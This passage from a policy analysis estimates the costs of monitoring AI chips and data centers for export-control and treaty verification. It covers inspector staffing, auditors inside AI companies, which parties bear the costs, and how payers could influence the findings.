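With 500 checks a year, the total is $10.9 million, and with 5,000 it is $11.8 million. CNAS says the same $10–12 million program could handle 30,000 checks, but at $200 each, the checks alone would cost $6 million, bringing the total to $16.8 million. In all three cases, most of the money pays to keep staff available, so the average cost per check falls from about $22,000 at 500 a year to $560 at 30,000.

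Removing a chip to mail it in would barely disrupt a data center. CNAS expects about 100 of every 2,000 chips (5%) to fail each year, so one more removal would fit into normal maintenance. Security is a more serious problem, because mailing in chips is one of the methods CSET found insecure. CNAS itself calls visits the "gold standard."

A version with visits would cost a little more. Its registry would list about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, including 2.9 million outside the US and China and 660,000 smuggled ones (the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, 2026). CNAS's formula requires about 1,660 checks a year for a registry of that size. If each check took two inspectors half a week, the program would need 37 inspectors and three headquarters staff, and would cost $16 million. Checking several chips on one trip could reduce the cost.

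CNAS designed its program to find out whether large-scale smuggling was happening. In 2023, its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Epoch AI now estimates from indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. If 660,000 of the 3.6 million chips are missing, a sample of just 15 would have a 95% chance of including one. Officials no longer need a sample to establish that smuggling exists, but the program would still help them find smugglers. At that rate, about 300 of the 1,660 checks would fail each year, and each failure would identify an owner who could not produce a chip.

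### Standing teams at large sites

An agreement that limits training may need inspectors who never leave, like the 30 Americans at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.

Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. If a large data center had two such posts, one at the loading dock and one in the control room, and five more inspectors to check chips, seals and logs during the day, its team would have 15 members and cost $6 million a year. Teams at all 86 large sites would need 1,290 people and cost $516 million a year. If the US and China each insisted on their own team at every site, the total would be just over $1 billion a year.

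For a site with 100,000 chips, worth $4.7 billion, the inspection team's annual cost of $6 million is 0.13% of the site's value. Over six years the team would cost $36 million, less than the lowest estimate of $49 million for a full set of taps, sensors and enclosures. Inspectors can't fully replace this equipment because they can't tell what the chips are calculating, but they could make some of the cameras and sealed enclosures unnecessary.

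A standing team of inspectors at a site with 1,000 chips would cost $6,000 per chip each year, or 13% of the site's value, which is too much to justify. Small sites would have to rely on occasional visits or move their chips to a larger, shared building.

Chip factories may be a better place for standing teams, because there are few of them and an unregistered chip is easiest to catch before it leaves the factory. Teams of 30 at ten factories would cost $120 million a year. The number of factories is an assumption, but Baker found that the major manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern plants, most of which presumably do not make leading AI chips.

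### Auditors inside AI companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they would work beside the staff. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and enter data centers.

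The proposal relies on monitoring that companies already do. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Auditors could have AI agents search this material for possible violations, starting with the jobs that use the most compute. They could then check rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that autonomously develop better ones, or limits on further training after a model's initial training.

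Choussat and Khoja call this "low cost" but do not estimate the cost. If ten companies had 50 auditors each, and each auditor cost $500,000 a year because AI specialists living abroad are expensive, the staff would cost $250 million a year. AI tools at $5 million per company would bring the total to $300 million. With 20 auditors per company the total would be $150 million, and with 100 it would be $550 million. These staffing levels are guesses, and the right number would depend mostly on how many people each company employs and how much of the reading AI can do.

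The larger drawback is the loss of secrecy, because the auditors would see almost everything a rival government might want to steal. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets already leak through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. That is partly true, but stealing a secret takes time and can fail, while an auditor with a login would have all of them on the first day. Companies would probably consider this the worst part of the plan. Their governments might accept it only if they were already very worried about AI.

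Auditors would also miss projects outside the companies they inspect. To find these, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute companies declare, and looking at satellite images and electricity use. That work needs additional staff.

| Staffing model | Staff | Yearly cost | What it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of exported chips, by visit | 40 | $16 million | Owners who no longer have their chips |
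| Regular visits to 986 sites worldwide | 126 | $50 million | Missing chips and broken seals |
| Auditors inside ten AI companies | 500 | $300 million | Forbidden research and training |
| Standing teams at 86 large sites | 1,290 | $516 million | Chips moving in or out, and changes to equipment |

Hiring inspectors could be harder than paying for them. The standing teams would need more than four times the staff of BIS's enforcement unit, and every member would need enough technical knowledge to notice when an operator is hiding something. Random checks of exported chips would need only 40 people, and BIS could begin with a pilot. CNAS estimated in 2023 that setting up the registry and using some of BIS's existing inspections would cost less than $1 million.

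## Who ends up bearing the cost, and whether paying gives control

AI chips are so scarce in 2026 that a chipmaker or data-center operator charged for monitoring would probably bear much of the cost itself. That will change as factories expand. Paying can give a company or government influence over the findings, especially if the payer chooses the equipment, holds the data or schedules inspections.

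### When companies can pass the cost on

How much of a cost sellers can pass on depends on how buyers and producers respond to prices. In a competitive market, the buyers' share is approximately:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose a monitoring feature adds $100 to the cost of each chip, and demand has an elasticity of 1. If supply has an elasticity of only 0.1, because factories are full, buyers pay about $9 more per chip and sellers absorb the other $91. If new factories raise the supply elasticity to 3, buyers pay $75 more.

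CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC has run its production lines for the most advanced AI chips near or above planned capacity since late 2025, and that a new factory takes two to four years to build. When the number of chips is fixed, their price depends on what buyers are willing to pay, and a buyer won't pay $100 more because a location check cost Nvidia $100.

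Nvidia's market power makes this less certain. A monopolist with spare capacity might pass on half of a cost, or more than all of it. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% means it charges roughly four times its direct costs. If it kept to that ratio, a feature that cost $100 to add would raise the price by $400. Nvidia may also be charging less than it could. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must list their customers and each customer's needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. A company that has to choose among its buyers could probably raise its price by $100 and still sell everything. But it could do that without a monitoring rule too, so the rule might be more of an excuse for the increase than the cause of it.

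Cloud operators, too, are probably already charging what customers will pay. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. If so, operators would have to absorb a new fee on the chips they own, but they could offer Nvidia less for future purchases.

| Market | If chipmakers pay | If operators pay |
|---|---|---|
| Supply is fixed and prices are as high as buyers will accept | Chipmakers bear most of the cost | Operators bear it for chips they own; chipmakers bear much of it for new chips |
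| Supply is fixed and chipmakers charge less than buyers would accept | Buyers bear it if chipmakers raise prices | Operators bear most of it |
| Supply can grow and every seller pays | Buyers bear much of it, and pass some on to AI users | Customers bear most of it |
| Supply can grow and only some sellers pay | Those sellers bear most of it | Those operators bear most of it |

Nvidia could hardly make memory companies share its monitoring costs, because they have plenty of other buyers. Memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in 2027, but the head of SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, says the memory shortage could last until 2030.

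Even if chipmakers eventually passed on the full cost, data centers would become only slightly more expensive. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* cites McKinsey estimates that servers make up 52% of a data center's capital cost, and semiconductors up to 87% of an AI server's value. Chips are therefore up to about 45% of the capital cost, and a 2% rise in their price would increase that cost by at most about 0.9%.

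### Lost computing power and lost sales

Slowing chips affects different people than making them more expensive does. If monitoring slows every chip by 1% and the number of chips is fixed, there is 1% less computing to sell. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price of computing would rise by about 2%. Operators' revenue would rise by about 1%, and users would pay more for less computing. CNAS says that AI companies short of compute have to raise prices, tighten usage limits, train smaller models or cut research. It also warns that academics could be priced out of the compute they need.

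Security circuits could have the same effect. If they took up 0.5% of each chip's area, TSMC's limited production would yield about 0.5% fewer chips. For 10 million H100s, that would mean 50,000 fewer chips, worth $1.7 billion at the launch price. Paying engineers to design the circuits would cost far less.

Scarcity weakens one of the chipmakers' main objections, that foreign customers will refuse to buy monitored chips, because Nvidia loses little money from a lost customer while others are waiting to buy. When regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its manufacturing capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered.

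The chip shortage makes this a good time to charge companies, because the charge would mostly reduce their profits and have little effect on how many chips TSMC makes. If governments paid instead, taxpayers would bear the cost and companies would keep the profits from the shortage.

### How a payer can influence the findings

The company that pays for monitoring often gets to choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents this as an advantage, because it gives industry "autonomy over process" while the Commerce Department can still require additional mechanisms. But a company has reason to choose the method that is cheapest or least likely to reveal a problem with a good customer.

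Nvidia already has several of these roles. It sells the chips, writes their firmware and supplies Fleet Intelligence, the tool that non-US neoclouds will have to use. It may soon also know who those neoclouds' customers are. Its new chief compliance officer will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia could lose a customer by reporting a diversion, though that doesn't mean it would hide one. Martin notes that Fleet Intelligence is open source. Outsiders can therefore read the code, but they can't tell from it whether Nvidia passes on every failed check.

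Whoever holds the data can decide what counts as a finding. Under the arrangement the CAIS Action Fund favors, companies would notify the government only "after confirming a diversion." Suppose 1,000 chips fail a location check, smugglers have taken 50 of them, and the company confirms only ten of those thefts. BIS would hear about ten chips and have no reason to look for the other 40. Requiring companies to report every unexplained failure would prevent this, but would give BIS many more leads to follow.

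Scheduling matters just as much. If Commerce chose audits under the Chip Security Act, they would only have to be "periodic," as Rehman pointed out, so an operator that hired its own auditors might also choose the dates. If its chips are away from the site for a quarter of the year, two visits on random days have a 44% chance of catching this (1 − 0.75²). The chance falls to almost zero if the operator knows the dates, because it can bring the chips back before each visit.

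A payer can also stop paying or threaten to. Inspectors are best protected from this when a law or treaty sets the payment by formula and requires it in advance.

Payments can also influence the people who write the rules. CSET describes a deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. On a $10,000 chip, that would be $1,500, many times the cost of a location check. The companies were willing to pay so much because the deal let them sell. But the government is supposed to restrict those sales, and the deal gives it a bad incentive because it earns more when more chips go to China.

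### Who should run the servers and keep the list

CSET wants BIS to certify an independent third party that would run both the landmark servers, which exchange signals with the chips, and the reporting servers.

Somebody also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. This is harder than it sounds, because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Feldgoise explains to Tavenner. If each new owner were responsible for reporting, a smuggler could just keep quiet. CSET therefore wants a single entity to know every chip's intended location and verify it, however often the chip changes hands. It names three candidates:

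- **BIS** has the export licenses and can investigate. But IAPS describes its technology as outdated, and companies may not want a government agency to hold a map of their hardware.
- **Chip designers** know their products' identities and can reach them through firmware. They would, however, be reporting on their own customers.
- **Trusted third parties** have no chips to sell. They would need a legal right to the data, and IAPS notes that no system yet exists for accrediting private export auditors.

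Nvidia could keep the list while an independent company ran the servers and reported every failed check to BIS and Nvidia at the same time. Chipmakers could pay that company through a compulsory fee, as long as only BIS could hire or dismiss it. If Nvidia chose the company and could replace it, the company would have much the same conflict of interest as Nvidia.

Even then, Nvidia would have some control, because its firmware signs the chips' replies. A third party that runs the servers but can't examine the firmware would have to trust those replies.

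### Equipment that rival countries can trust

Between rival countries, who supplies the equipment can matter more than its price. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. A government that suspects this of chips it buys would be very unlikely to accept an American sensor in its most important data centers, even for free.

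Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same device, with a public design that is as simple as possible. The countries could develop it jointly and watch each other's factories. The country receiving the devices would scan them and take apart a random sample.

The host should choose which units to examine, and only after the supplier has delivered the whole batch. Suppose 100 large sites need 1.25 million power sensors, one per server. If the supplier had altered 1% of them, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered sensor. At $2,000 each, the highest price in the earlier sketch of a site's costs, destroying 299 sensors would cost about $600,000. Once the sensors are in place, the inspectors can pick their own random sample to check for tampering by the host.

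Sampling works only if the examiners can recognize a bad unit. For a complex chip, they may have to remove dozens of layers and scan each with an electron microscope, so it helps to keep the devices simple. A flaw in the shared design would be in every unit, so none would look unusual. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A suspicious government might therefore insist on a new joint design, in which each side has to justify every choice.

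Another suggestion is for each bloc to make the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each wants an enclosure that the other can't defeat. The suggestion excludes the processor that controls a chip's operating license, because the bloc that made it might be able to restrict the other's chips.

Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and operate the computers in the cluster that re-runs declared work. The inspected side would control the room around the computers, block radio signals, and check what data and storage devices leave.

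In each of these arrangements, either country could pay without becoming the supplier. If China and the US each put half the money into a fund, the fund could buy sensors of an agreed design from a factory that both can watch. Contributing more would not give either country secret access. The fund should be fairly easy to check, since Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can be verified today, unlike rules about what data centers compute.

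### One bill and four payers

Suppose an agreement covers 100 data centers with 100,000 chips each, somewhat more than the 86 large sites in Epoch AI's explorer. The costs in the first year could be:

- **Development (F):** $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for their research program.
- **Chip features (cN):** $100 × 10 million chips = $1 billion. The $100 is an assumption.
- **Site equipment (sM):** $49 million × 100 sites = $4.9 billion, using the low estimate for a full set.
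- **Inspectors (wI):** $400,000 × 1,500 people = $600 million, for a standing team of 15 at each site.

total = $0.1 billion + $1 billion + $4.9 billion + $0.6 billion = $6.6 billion

The sites would cost about $470 billion to build, so this is 1.4% of their value. In later years, the inspectors would still cost $600 million, and new chips, new sites and replacements would add to that. If monitoring also slowed the sites by 1%, the lost capacity would be worth another $4.7 billion.

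If chipmakers paid for everything, they would pay $660 per chip. Nvidia sells about half of the chips, so it would owe $3.3 billion if the charge were based on the number of chips. If the charge were based on computing power, Nvidia would owe at least $4.4 billion, because its chips provide over 66% of the total. Chipmakers would also be paying for equipment in other companies' buildings, and would want a say in which equipment was used.

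Operators would owe $66 million per site and could pass little of it on to customers while chips are scarce. If national governments or an international body paid, taxpayers would bear the cost. An international budget would spread the cost over more countries, but a single large contributor could put the program at risk by paying late.

A mixed split would give each part of the bill to a different payer:

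- **Public money for development**, because every chipmaker and country could use the designs. So far, philanthropy has paid for some of this. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and another $2–10 million expected from a program announced in 2025.
- **Chipmakers for chip features**, because they can do the most to make them cheaper.
- **Operators for site equipment**, because they lose the most from delay. A $4.7 billion site that stood idle for a year would waste about $780 million, 16 times the cost of the equipment.
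- **Shared funds for inspectors**, so that no company or single government can dismiss them.

| Payer | Paying for everything, first year | What that compares with | Mixed split, first year | Mixed split, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $6.6 billion | 1.9% of the H100's launch price on each chip | $1 billion | $100 per new chip |
| Operators | $6.6 billion | 1.4% of the cost of the sites | $4.9 billion | $49 million per new site, plus replacements |
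| National governments | $6.6 billion | 15 times BIS's requested budget for 2027 | $0.1 billion | Redesigns |
| International body | $6.6 billion | Over 16 times the combined cost of the nuclear, test-ban and chemical weapons inspectorates | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion a year |

Even under the mixed split, the international body would need more money than those three programs combined. Replacing the standing teams with a week-long monthly visit to each site would cut the cost of inspectors to about $21 million.

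### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

The next table changes one part of the bill at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Part of the bill | Total if it is ten times smaller | Total if it is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $6.5 billion, mostly site equipment | $7.5 billion, mostly site equipment |
| Chip features | $5.7 billion, mostly site equipment | $15.6 billion, mostly chip features |
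| Site equipment | $2.2 billion, with chip features the largest part | $50.7 billion, almost all site equipment |
| Inspectors | $6.1 billion, mostly site equipment | $12 billion, half of it for inspectors |

Development never exceeds about 13% of the total bill, so a government would save very little by holding back funding for it. The total stays below 11% of what the sites cost, though operators would certainly object if it came close to that level.

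The conclusion that operators would pay the most is much less certain. It fails if chip features or inspectors cost ten times as much, or if site equipment costs a tenth as much. Site equipment is also the hardest cost to estimate, because much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. If a treaty paused AI training today, data centers would therefore probably have to shut down until the tools were ready.

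The reasons for keeping payers away from the data are the same whether the system costs $2 billion or $50 billion, because a company with access to it could hide failed checks in either case.

### The case against splitting the bill

With four payers, it can be hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a chip stops responding to location checks, the chipmaker may blame the operator's network, the operator may blame the firmware, and both may blame the servers. The inspectors may say they weren't given money to visit. If one organization paid for and ran everything, all complaints would go to it.

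Splitting the cost also makes a shortfall more likely. If each of the four payers has a 95% chance of paying in full in a given year, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all four pay in full is only 81%. The parts of the system depend on one another. Without the $600 million for inspectors, $6 billion worth of chip features and site equipment would produce records that nobody checked.

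Finally, each payer will try to save its own money, even when that costs the others more. For example, if spending an extra $50 per chip made a quarter of the site equipment unnecessary, it would cost chipmakers $500 million and save operators about $1.2 billion. A single payer would spend the extra money, but in a mixed system the chipmakers would refuse unless the operators compensated them.

A single authority could fix some of these problems by approving the whole design, deciding who has to repair what, and moving costs between payers when that lowers the total. If a chipmaker or operator failed to pay, the authority could do the work with money from a reserve and bill the company, or suspend its export license. Governments are harder to penalize, so the reserve should cover at least a year of inspectors' salaries, which is $600 million in this example.
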